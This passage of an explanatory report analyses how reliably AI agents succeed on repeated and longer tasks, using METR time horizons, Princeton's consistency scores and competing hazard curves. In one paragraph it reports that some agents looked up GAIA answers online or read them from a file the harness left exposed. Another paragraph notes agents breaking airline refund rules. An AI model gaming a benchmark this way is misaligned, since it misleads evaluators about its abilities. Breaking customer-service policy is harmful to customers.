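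The retailer could check whether the trend applies by running its own test requests on the last six or so models from its suppliers. If the success rate rises steadily with release date, the retailer has some basis for a forecast, and the scatter around the line shows how far the next model's result might be from that forecast. The three OpenAI models that got progressively worse at the business tasks would have produced a falling line while their public benchmark scores rose.

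AI companies have begun to publish similar checks on their own work. In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compared their results with METR's trend. Naam found an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on research tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend with Epoch's index gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

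Some of this gap comes from the people whose completion times METR measures. An expert in the relevant field may finish a task up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, and adjusting for that would reduce the gap to a factor of about three for OpenAI and four for Google. A constant gap would also have a limited effect on a forecast, since even the full factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time.

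Naam's more serious claim is that AI performance is improving more slowly on real work than on the benchmark. In September, he read OpenAI's first set of monthly results as showing that the 80% horizon stayed flat from January to July 2026. In November, he found that it had grown much more slowly from June to October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend. If the growth rates differ, the gap widens every month, so adding a fixed delay to the forecast can't correct for it.

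OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate on tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Both readings can be right. Logistic curves through OpenAI's two bands, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubled roughly every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The 80% figures are rough because they extrapolate from tasks of at least two hours to much shorter ones. But they show how agents could become much better at long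 tasks while the length of task they complete 80% of the time barely changes.

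## Whether consistency rises with accuracy

A correct forecast of average success can still mislead an owner who needs the same request to succeed every time. The average only limits pass^k to a range, from the average to the power k (if all tasks are equally hard) up to the average itself. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, so its pass^8 could have been anywhere from 2% to 61%, and it was about 25%. To forecast pass^k from average success, the owner also needs to know how unevenly failures fall across tasks and whether that changes as models improve.

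### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked for such a change in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark in which an agent has to search the web, read files and reason over several steps, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 tasks because errors had already been found in them. For example, some answer keys included flight cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench.

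Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then gave it five paraphrases of each task, changed the format of its tools and data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost a similar amount.
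- Predictability covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that the agent keeps when the wording, format or tools change.

The researchers scored safety separately, because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

They conclude that accuracy improved greatly over 24 months but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

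### The outcome-consistency score and its correction

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

The preprint used a different formula, which divided the variance of the five results by p(1 − p) and subtracted this ratio from 1. It calculated the variance with the correction for estimating a population's variance from a sample. For pass-or-fail results, that correction made the ratio 5/4 whenever the runs disagreed, so the score was −0.25, which the software raised to 0. Readers of the preprint spotted the mistake.

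| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected score | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The preprint score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. An agent that improved from two successes in five runs of a task to four did not score any higher. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, based on the faulty formula.

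The corrected score is still slightly too high when there are few runs. A task with a true 50% chance of success should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.20 on average, because chance alone makes most sets of five uneven. A measured score of 0.58 corresponds to about 0.48 with unlimited runs. The score is also imprecise on τ-bench, where a change from five successes to three on one task shifts the average over 26 tasks by almost 0.04.

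### Why the score can stay flat while an agent improves

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. If its success rate on a task rises from 0% to 50%, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, and returns to 1 only when the agent always succeeds. Success rates of 10% and 90% both give a consistency of 0.64. An agent could instead switch from never solving a task to always solving it, one task at a time, and its average consistency would stay at 1 as its accuracy rose.

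On GAIA, the least accurate model was about as consistent as the most accurate agents. That model, Claude 3 Haiku, got 12.9% of runs right and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The four most accurate agents got 68.5% to 79.2% of runs right and scored 0.83 or 0.84. The two lowest consistency scores, both 0.58, belonged to agents that succeeded about a third of the time.

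A more useful number for the retailer is the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. With five runs per task, it follows from the two published figures:

pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency)

This works because a task's consistency score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), and the share of pairs of runs that both succeed is p − (5/4)p(1 − p). The next table applies the formula to five of the agents on GAIA. The last column divides pass^2 by accuracy, which gives the chance that a success will repeat.

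| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Both of two runs succeed | A success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.84 | 8% | 61% |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 20% | 78% |
| 33.2% (GPT-5.2) | 0.58 | 20% | 60% |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 50% | 80% |
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 74% | 94% |

The agents in the first and last rows have the same consistency score, but the last is nine times as likely to succeed twice. For all 15 agents, pass^2, the rate of success in two runs out of two, is 5 to 13 points below accuracy. A good forecast of average accuracy on GAIA would therefore have given a fair forecast of pass^2. However, it would have missed that GPT-5.2, in the third row, was right more often than the agent in the second row but no more likely to be right twice.

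The same property affects some of the study's other findings. Smaller models often scored at least as high as larger ones for consistency. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. But a small model that fails most tasks will also score well for consistency. Some agents became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, and the researchers suspect that these agents were failing more regularly.

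Faults in the test can also raise the consistency score. In the preprint, the GAIA agents failed every task with a spreadsheet because their software lacked a component, and these failures counted as consistent behaviour. Some agents also found GAIA's answers online, or could have read them in a file the harness left accessible. An agent that looks up the answer is both accurate and consistent. The final version fixes these problems, so its scores are not comparable with the preprint's.

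### What drives the overall score

The tracker averages each agent's scores over both benchmarks. The table compares three of the 15.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| Same outcome | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Similar cost and time | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
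| Confidence matches average success | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy kept after tool faults | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept after format changes | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept after paraphrasing | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, and the most accurate agent was slightly less consistent than GPT-5.2 in both respects. Most agents handled tool faults and format changes well, so those scores had little room to rise. Paraphrasing still caused trouble, which matters to a retailer because customers word the same request in different ways.

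About four fifths of the difference in overall reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and the most accurate agent comes from predictability. In the overall score, predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and its result on each task, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that always reports 100% confidence therefore gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent scored 0.81 for predictability with an accuracy of 0.80, and its confidence separated successes from failures barely better than guessing, which would score 0.5. We would expect these scores from an agent that is nearly certain on every task. Its predictability score is high because it is usually right.

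Part of the overall score therefore rises automatically with accuracy, and another part can fall when a weak agent improves. Across the 15 agents, accuracy correlates at 0.92 with overall reliability but only 0.43 with outcome consistency. The amount by which reliability "lags" accuracy means little, because the two scales do not measure progress in the same units. The scores for order of actions and for separating successes from failures are better evidence that some useful properties have not improved with accuracy.

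The same model's consistency can also differ between benchmarks. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page lists an outcome consistency of 0.80 on τ-bench and 0.58 on GAIA. An owner therefore can't assume that a consistency score from one kind of work will hold for another.

On safety, recent models broke the airline's rules less often than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-4o judged the violations, which adds some error.

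### Whether enough accuracy makes consistency redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring consistency separately because an owner can work around an agent that always fails on the same requests, but not one that fails equally often at random. They accept that a perfect agent would also be consistent, but argue that the separate measure is still needed because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep moving to harder tasks as models improve.

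The limits on pass^k show how accurate an agent has to be before the objection holds.

| Average success | All 5 runs succeed | All 20 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% to 80% | 1% to 80% |
| 98% | 90% to 98% | 67% to 98% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% to 99.9% | 98% to 99.9% |

A forecast of 99.9% average accuracy is almost a forecast of dependable success, at least over 20 runs, but a forecast of 98%, the refund agent's accuracy, is not. This supports Rabanser and colleagues' view that unpredictable failures stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

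However, the outcome-consistency score is a poor guide to dependability near the top of the range. With many runs, an agent with 98% accuracy cannot score below 0.92. If its failures were spread evenly across tasks, it would score 0.92 and complete 20 runs out of 20 on 67% of tasks. If they all fell on the same 2% of tasks, it would score 1.00 and complete all 20 runs on 98% of tasks. Agents with similar scores can therefore differ greatly in dependability, and the retailer would do better to estimate pass^k directly.

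If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, Rabanser and colleagues calculate, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. The researchers reject this forecast because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. Scores from 18 months of models, nearly all of them well below 90%, are not enough to determine which assumption is right. An agent could also score 100% on this scale while failing half of its tasks, if it always solved the other half in the same way, always failed on the same tasks, and could tell which were which.

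### Repeated success on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) studied how reliability changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and split them into four equal groups by how long each task would take a person. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. The table gives single-run success in the simpler harness.

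| Human time | Average of 10 models | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-4.5 Air | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 94.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 89.9% | 44.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 66.7% | 54.5% | 34.3% |

Success on short tasks was a weak predictor of success on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost equal on the shortest tasks but 20 points apart on the longest, and GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place to fourth. With partial credit for completed steps, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more needed only four to eight tool calls. A retailer that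 plans to give its agent longer jobs should therefore test it on those jobs instead of extrapolating from its results on refunds.

We can learn less about consistency from these results. Khanal and colleagues define reliability as success in all repeated runs, but their main tables report single runs. DeepSeek V3's pass^3 could be anywhere from 80% to 93% on the shortest tasks and from 51% to 80% on the longest, so the drop between them could have been anything from almost nothing to 42 points.

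Khanal and colleagues' measure of variability has the same weakness as outcome consistency. It divides the variance of success on long tasks by the variance on short ones. The four strongest models had ratios of 2.4 to 2.6 and the weakest had 0.26, which they read as a sign that high variability comes with capability. Most of this difference follows from the success rates themselves, because a pass-or-fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. A strong model that drops from 93% on short tasks to 83% on long ones moves towards 50%, so its variance rises. A weak model that drops from 18% to 5% moves away from 50%, so its variance falls. For GLM-4.5 Air, p(1 − p) alone gives a ratio of 2.35, close to the measured 2.37.

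Khanal and colleagues also report that two of the best models "melted down" most often, DeepSeek V3 in 19% of the longest runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. They detected meltdowns by measuring how varied an agent's tool calls were within a window of five. To reach their threshold, an agent has to use at least four different tools in five calls. That could equally be normal, busy work, so these rates are not good evidence that stronger models are less dependable.

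They recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%. That would be true only if finishing one part finished the whole task. If a task had four parts that all had to succeed, and each did so 92.9% of the time, the whole task would succeed 74% of the time, less than the original 79.8%. Splitting helps if someone checks each part and the agent can retry the ones that fail.

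Missing runs can distort such comparisons. In a trial of the benchmark, three models ran out of their daily allowance after the short tasks and before the long ones. This raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%. A retailer would also overestimate its success rate if its log left out runs that timed out, since long requests are the most likely to time out.

### Human interventions in real use

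Benchmarks cannot show how often people have to step in once an agent is at work. IntuitionLabs' guide to long-running agents, which compiles figures from other sources, reports that 73% of sampled tool calls had a human in the loop in some form. This figure measures supervision and cannot be converted into a failure rate, because it counts a person who approves an action unchanged the same as one who stops a mistake.

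If staff at the refund desk review all 500 requests a day and correct ten, they are involved in 100% of runs but correct 2%. If the owner then lets the agent handle simple returns alone, involvement might fall to 10% without any change in the agent. To make a forecast, the retailer should log how many runs staff reviewed, how many they changed, and how they chose which ones to review.

Supervision also changes how much consistency the owner needs. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable when it works alone. Staff could instead check only the requests the agent is least sure about. How well this works depends more on how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures than on its accuracy. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 on this separation. If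 failures are rare, confidence follows a bell curve for both successes and failures, and staff check the less confident half of requests, they would catch about 56% of that agent's mistakes, little better than the 50% they would catch by checking half at random. The agent with the highest overall reliability was less accurate, at 74.6%, but scored 0.75 on separation, so under the same assumptions staff would catch about 83% of its mistakes.

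## From 50% success to 99%

An agent that works without supervision usually needs a success rate of 99% or more, but most of the evidence about AI agents concerns tasks that they complete 50% or 80% of the time. To predict when agents will reach 99%, forecasters have to assume how quickly the success rate rises as tasks get shorter. Several curves fit the available data about equally well but imply dates for 99% that are a year or more apart.

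### Why the evidence stops near 80%

METR reports time horizons at a 50% success rate because that rate is the easiest to estimate robustly, as Toby Ord explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). At 50%, a test produces about as many failures as successes, but at 99%, 100 runs produce about one failure, and a single faulty answer key could double that count.

METR's suite also has too few tasks. Its roughly 230 tasks range from one second to 30 hours of human work, so only a small share are close to any given length. A commenter replying to Adams in *George Adams's Shortform* points out that nobody has 1,000 different one-minute tasks. A tester could run 40 such tasks 25 times each, but a strong model would probably pass every run because the 40 happened not to include a task it fails. Those 1,000 successes would still be compatible with the model failing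 7% of one-minute tasks.

Even the 80% horizon is partly an assumption, because METR reads it off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon.

### Three curves through the same point

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes. METR (2026) stresses that this measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent can work independently. Let h be the 50% horizon, S(t) the success rate on tasks of length t, and T(p) the task length at which the success rate is p.

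Ord's explanation is a constant hazard. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate, which gives an exponential curve:

- S(t) = 2^(−t/h)
- T(p) = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

For 99% success, ln(1/0.99) is 0.01005. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.0145, and multiplying that by 960 minutes gives about 14 minutes. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

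The Weibull curve lets the hazard change during a task:

- S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)
- T(p) = h × (ln(1/p) / ln 2)^(1/k)

The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant if the shape parameter k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's data and found a k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. Because of this result, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

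For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard makes short tasks less reliable, because more of the risk comes at the start. With k at 0.8, the 99% horizon is 960 × 0.0145^1.25, or about 5 minutes.

METR's own curve, described earlier, is the log-logistic:

- S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
- T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With a slope β of 0.8, the 99% horizon is 960 × (1/99)^1.25, or about 3 minutes.

| Curve with a 16-hour 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
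|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 83 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.8 | 3.9 hours | 5 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 2.8 hours | 3 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.654 | 2.8 hours | 1.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

The last row is the Weibull curve that passes through the log-logistic's 50% and 80% points. For tasks much shorter than h, the failure rate is about (t/h)^β for the log-logistic and 0.69 × (t/h)^k for the Weibull, so the exponent matters most. When both exponents are 0.8, the Weibull has the longer 99% horizon. To match the log-logistic's 50% and 80% horizons, the Weibull needs a smaller exponent, which makes its 99% horizon half as long as the log-logistic's.

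The gap is even wider in fits to METR's data, where Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. A Weibull shape of 0.6 and a log-logistic slope of 1.1 would produce a gap of about that size.

Neither curve clearly fits the data better. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted seven models better and the log-logistic seven others, with a slight overall advantage for the log-logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

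Much more data could separate the curves. On three-minute tasks, the last two curves in the table predict failure rates of 1.0% and 1.6%. Having an 80% chance of telling these rates apart would require about 2,500 different three-minute tasks, more than ten times the number of tasks in METR's whole suite. Hamilton estimates that much rarer failures would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

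### How long 99% would take

The 99% horizon has to grow from a few minutes to 16 hours before the agent can complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time. With a constant hazard, this requires 69-fold growth, or 6.1 doublings, which takes about 24 months if horizons double every four months. The log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 requires 312-fold growth, or 8.3 doublings, which takes about 33 months. The two Weibull curves in the table give 31 and 37 months.

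Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds about 13 months with a constant hazard and 17 months with the log-logistic. Ord originally estimated longer times, about four years for 99% and six for 99.9%, because he used a doubling time of seven months.

The choice of curve matters for short tasks too. METR's software tasks are a poor guide to refunds, but suppose they applied and a refund takes a person five minutes. At 500 requests a day, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would make about two mistakes a day with a constant hazard, five with a Weibull shape of 0.8 and seven with the log-logistic. Agents would reach the owner's target of 99.9% in about 7 months with the constant hazard, 17 with the Weibull and 19 with the log-logistic.

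All these waits assume that better models stretch the curve without changing its shape, so that every horizon grows by the same factor. METR's original results support this, since the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the web version of Ord's essay, argues that the hazard must therefore be falling by the same factor at every point in a task as agents improve, whatever the curve's shape.

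That argument works for a constant hazard and for any Weibull curve, but not for the log-logistic. With the log-logistic curve above, halving the hazard everywhere makes the 50% horizon 3.9 times as long but the 99% horizon only 2.4 times as long. The hazard on this curve is already low late in a long task, so a small reduction extends the 50% horizon a lot. If developers improved agents only in this way, and the 50% horizon kept doubling every four months, agents would take about 29 years to reach 99% success on 16-hour tasks. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much the 33-month forecast depends on the curve keeping the same shape.

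An agent may also have a small chance of failing on any task, however short. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by the statistician Alex Barry, includes a log-logistic curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%. He based this ceiling loosely on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. With this ceiling and a slope of 0.8, an agent with a log-logistic parameter h of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 1.3 minutes and could not reach 99.9% on tasks of any length. Like the floor on the refund agent's failure rate, the ceiling would be hard to detect from results near 50%.

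### What the 80%-to-50% ratios show

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is a rough check on the shape. A constant hazard implies a ratio of 0.32 for every model. For the log-logistic, the ratio is 4^(−1/β), which is 0.25 when the slope β is 1 and 0.18 when it is 0.8. The last two columns of this table show each model's results extrapolated to 99%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 99%, constant hazard | 99%, log-logistic |
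|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 51 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 0.10 | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 | 15 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The Opus 4.5 figures are METR's first estimates. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds the 50% horizon to 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR later raised its estimate of that horizon to 5.3 hours using its larger task suite.

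Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is close to 0.32, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. Opus 4.5's ratio is much too low for a constant hazard. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's hazard to fall steeply during a task, as it does for people, and was puzzled when Hamilton's fit gave the model a shape similar to other models'.

The last column is hard to believe. It implies that Opus 4.5's 99% horizon is a fifth as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although its 50% horizon is almost five times as long, and that the 99% horizon grew 11-fold between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview while the 50% horizon grew by less than half. Small errors in the slope probably explain much of this, because extrapolating to 99% magnifies them.

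Barry's analysis for METR identifies several sources of such errors. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised steep curves. This generally lowered 80% horizons, and it raised 50% horizons for the strongest models. Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect, because the log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them and a few failures flatten the whole fit.

Barry tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results on longer tasks hadn't changed. This happened because the formula uses a single slope for all tasks, from those that take a few seconds to those that take a whole day.

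Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for these errors might raise 80% horizons by about 20% and lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though he considers both figures very uncertain.

He also compared alternative curves by predicting each model's results on task families left out of the fit. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. This suggests that much of the variation in the ratios is noise, and somewhat supports forecasts that keep the curve's shape unchanged. Weibull curves and most of the other log-logistic versions predicted nearly as well, so it remains unclear which formula to use at 99%.

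The ratio also depends on the suite and the method of analysis. Zhao refitted METR's data for Opus 4.5, and the resulting slopes imply a ratio of 0.25 on the older suite and 0.18 on the newer one. METR's first estimate on the older suite was 0.09.

### Why one curve cannot show whether the hazard falls

Hamilton and Ord concluded from the shape of the success curve that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Differences between tasks can produce the same shape, as Ord had noted in a footnote to his 2025 essay. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each kind has a constant hazard. The agent's 50% horizon is 32 hours for easy tasks and 2 hours for hard ones.

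| Task length | Success on easy kind | Success on hard kind | Average success | Both of two runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 50% | 73% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 25% |

If all tasks had the same constant hazard, average success would fall from 73% at two hours to 53% at four. It falls only to 58% because most of the remaining successes are on the easy kind of task. No individual run becomes safer as it goes on, although an analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that it does. The retailer's pooled failure rate slowed down for the same reason when one kind of fault took longer to repair.

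Zhao proves that this ambiguity affects every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. In his model, each task's difficulty multiplies its hazard by the same factor throughout the task. A log-logistic curve with slope β can come from tasks with any Weibull shape k of at least β. A slope of 0.8 could therefore come from a hazard that falls slightly within each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). More single runs would make the curve more precise but would not show which is true.

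### What pairs of runs add

Running the same task twice can separate these explanations. In the table, the chance that two runs both succeed on a two-hour task is 58%, the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a four-hour task. With a constant hazard, two separate two-hour runs have the same total risk of failure as one four-hour run, whatever the mix of difficulties.

If the hazard falls during a task, two short runs are riskier than one long run, because each has to get through the dangerous early part. If the hazard rises, two short runs are safer, since neither reaches the dangerous later part. Zhao expresses this as a formula. A task of difficulty Z has the success rate

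p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale. Squaring p doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k). If tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulties, then averaging over tasks gives

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

A forecaster can therefore plot single-run success and pass^2 against task length, and find the ratio of the task lengths at which the two curves reach the same success rate. A ratio of 2 indicates a constant hazard, a larger ratio indicates a falling hazard, and a smaller ratio indicates a rising one.

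The differences in pass^2 are small. For a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, pass^2 at the 50% horizon is 33% if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. Distinguishing a k of 0.8 from a k of 1 takes many tasks.

Zhao applied this method to METR's public records of individual runs on its older and newer suites. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. Many of the intervals are wide, so this does not rule out a falling hazard.

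For many of the strongest models, the entire interval was in the range that corresponds to a rising hazard. The table shows the number of such models among those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

| Runs included | Older suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
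| Only tasks with estimated lengths | not available | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5 on the older suite, the factor was 1.23 for pairs from different batches, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.45, well below the 2 that a constant hazard would give. For Opus 4.6 on the newer suite, it was 1.48, but the interval of 1.2 to 2.1 includes 2. The evidence for a rising hazard on the newer suite disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. This could be because those tasks differ from the rest, because errors in the estimated times affect the result, or because using fewer tasks widens the intervals.

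### The assumptions behind Zhao's result

Zhao's conclusion depends on several assumptions that cannot be verified from METR's records, including that runs of the same task are independent, at least across batches. If runs tend to succeed or fail together for some other reason, pass^2 will be too high and the hazard will seem to rise. In the newer suite, a correlation of 0.26 to 0.65, depending on the model, would be enough to move the strongest models' estimates to a constant hazard.

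The method also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, and that METR's decisions to rerun or exclude runs don't depend on the results in a way that distorts the comparison. Finally, it assumes that average success follows a log-logistic curve. When Zhao dropped that last assumption, the intervals became too wide to be useful.

Even if all this holds, k describes how an agent's error rate changes during a task only if a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR's one-hour and eight-hour tasks are different pieces of work, and the longer ones may be harder from the first minute, for example because they involve larger programs. In that case, a k above 1 would mean that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need, and agents might not become more error-prone as they work.

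The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, and takes responsibility for checking the results. The argument that one success curve cannot show whether the hazard rises or falls rests on well-established mathematics, and the two-kind example is enough to confirm it. The evidence for a rising hazard is much weaker. Together, the argument and the evidence remove the main reason for Ord's revision, but they do not show that his original assumption of a constant hazard was right.

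### Other reanalyses of the same runs

As noted earlier, repeated runs of the same task tend to agree, which is another sign that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen calculated that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's run sets, while METR's curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent. Their preferred model therefore gives each task its own difficulty, allows for correlation between runs of the same task, and replaces the straight line between log human time and average difficulty with a flexible curve. It predicted held-out tasks better than the log-logistic model with a shared slope on all 12 measures.

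Those measures test predictions overall and near 50% and 80%, but not specifically at 99%. Fithian and Nguyen also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tiny change in a model's success rate could move its 99% horizon from 2 minutes to 30. The 99% horizons of 3, 5 and 14 minutes in the 16-hour example all lie in this range.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also modelled differences in difficulty, and found that they hardly affect the 50% horizon but greatly affect the 80% horizon. In his model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty that takes a person 21 minutes. But its success rate over all tasks of a given length would average 80% only if those tasks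 took a person 0.8 minutes, because the hard ones lower the average. The second figure applies to an owner who cannot choose which tasks arrive.

METR's figure for the same model is 15 minutes. Moss first thought METR had calculated the horizon for a task of average difficulty. METR's researchers replied that fitting a curve to all tasks together comes closer to his second definition, and he withdrew the claim. Barry's analysis, which also allows for differences in difficulty, gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects Moss's estimate is so low because his method counts errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The two analyses therefore adjust METR's 80% horizons in opposite directions. No one has measured 99% horizons well enough to make the same comparison.

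Zhao also describes two other preprints from October 2026. Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which agents succeed in all four of four runs half the time. On average, it was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the older suite and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. With a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter. At a four-month doubling time, agents would reach a given length by this stricter standard only about five months after reaching it by the ordinary one, whereas reaching it at 99% success would take 24 months or more. The four-run standard is easier to meet than 99% because an agent can pass it by always solving half the tasks and never solving the rest.

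Mahendrakar argues that the constant-hazard curve, the log-logistic curve and a third account based on individual steps describe different levels of the same data. In this view, which account is right barely affects the trend at 50% but affects every forecast of high reliability. Mahendrakar recommends measuring each task's success rate with repeated attempts and publishing the distribution of those rates. For the retailer, this would show whether a 99% average means that every kind of refund fails occasionally or that a few kinds always fail.

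### The experiment that would decide it

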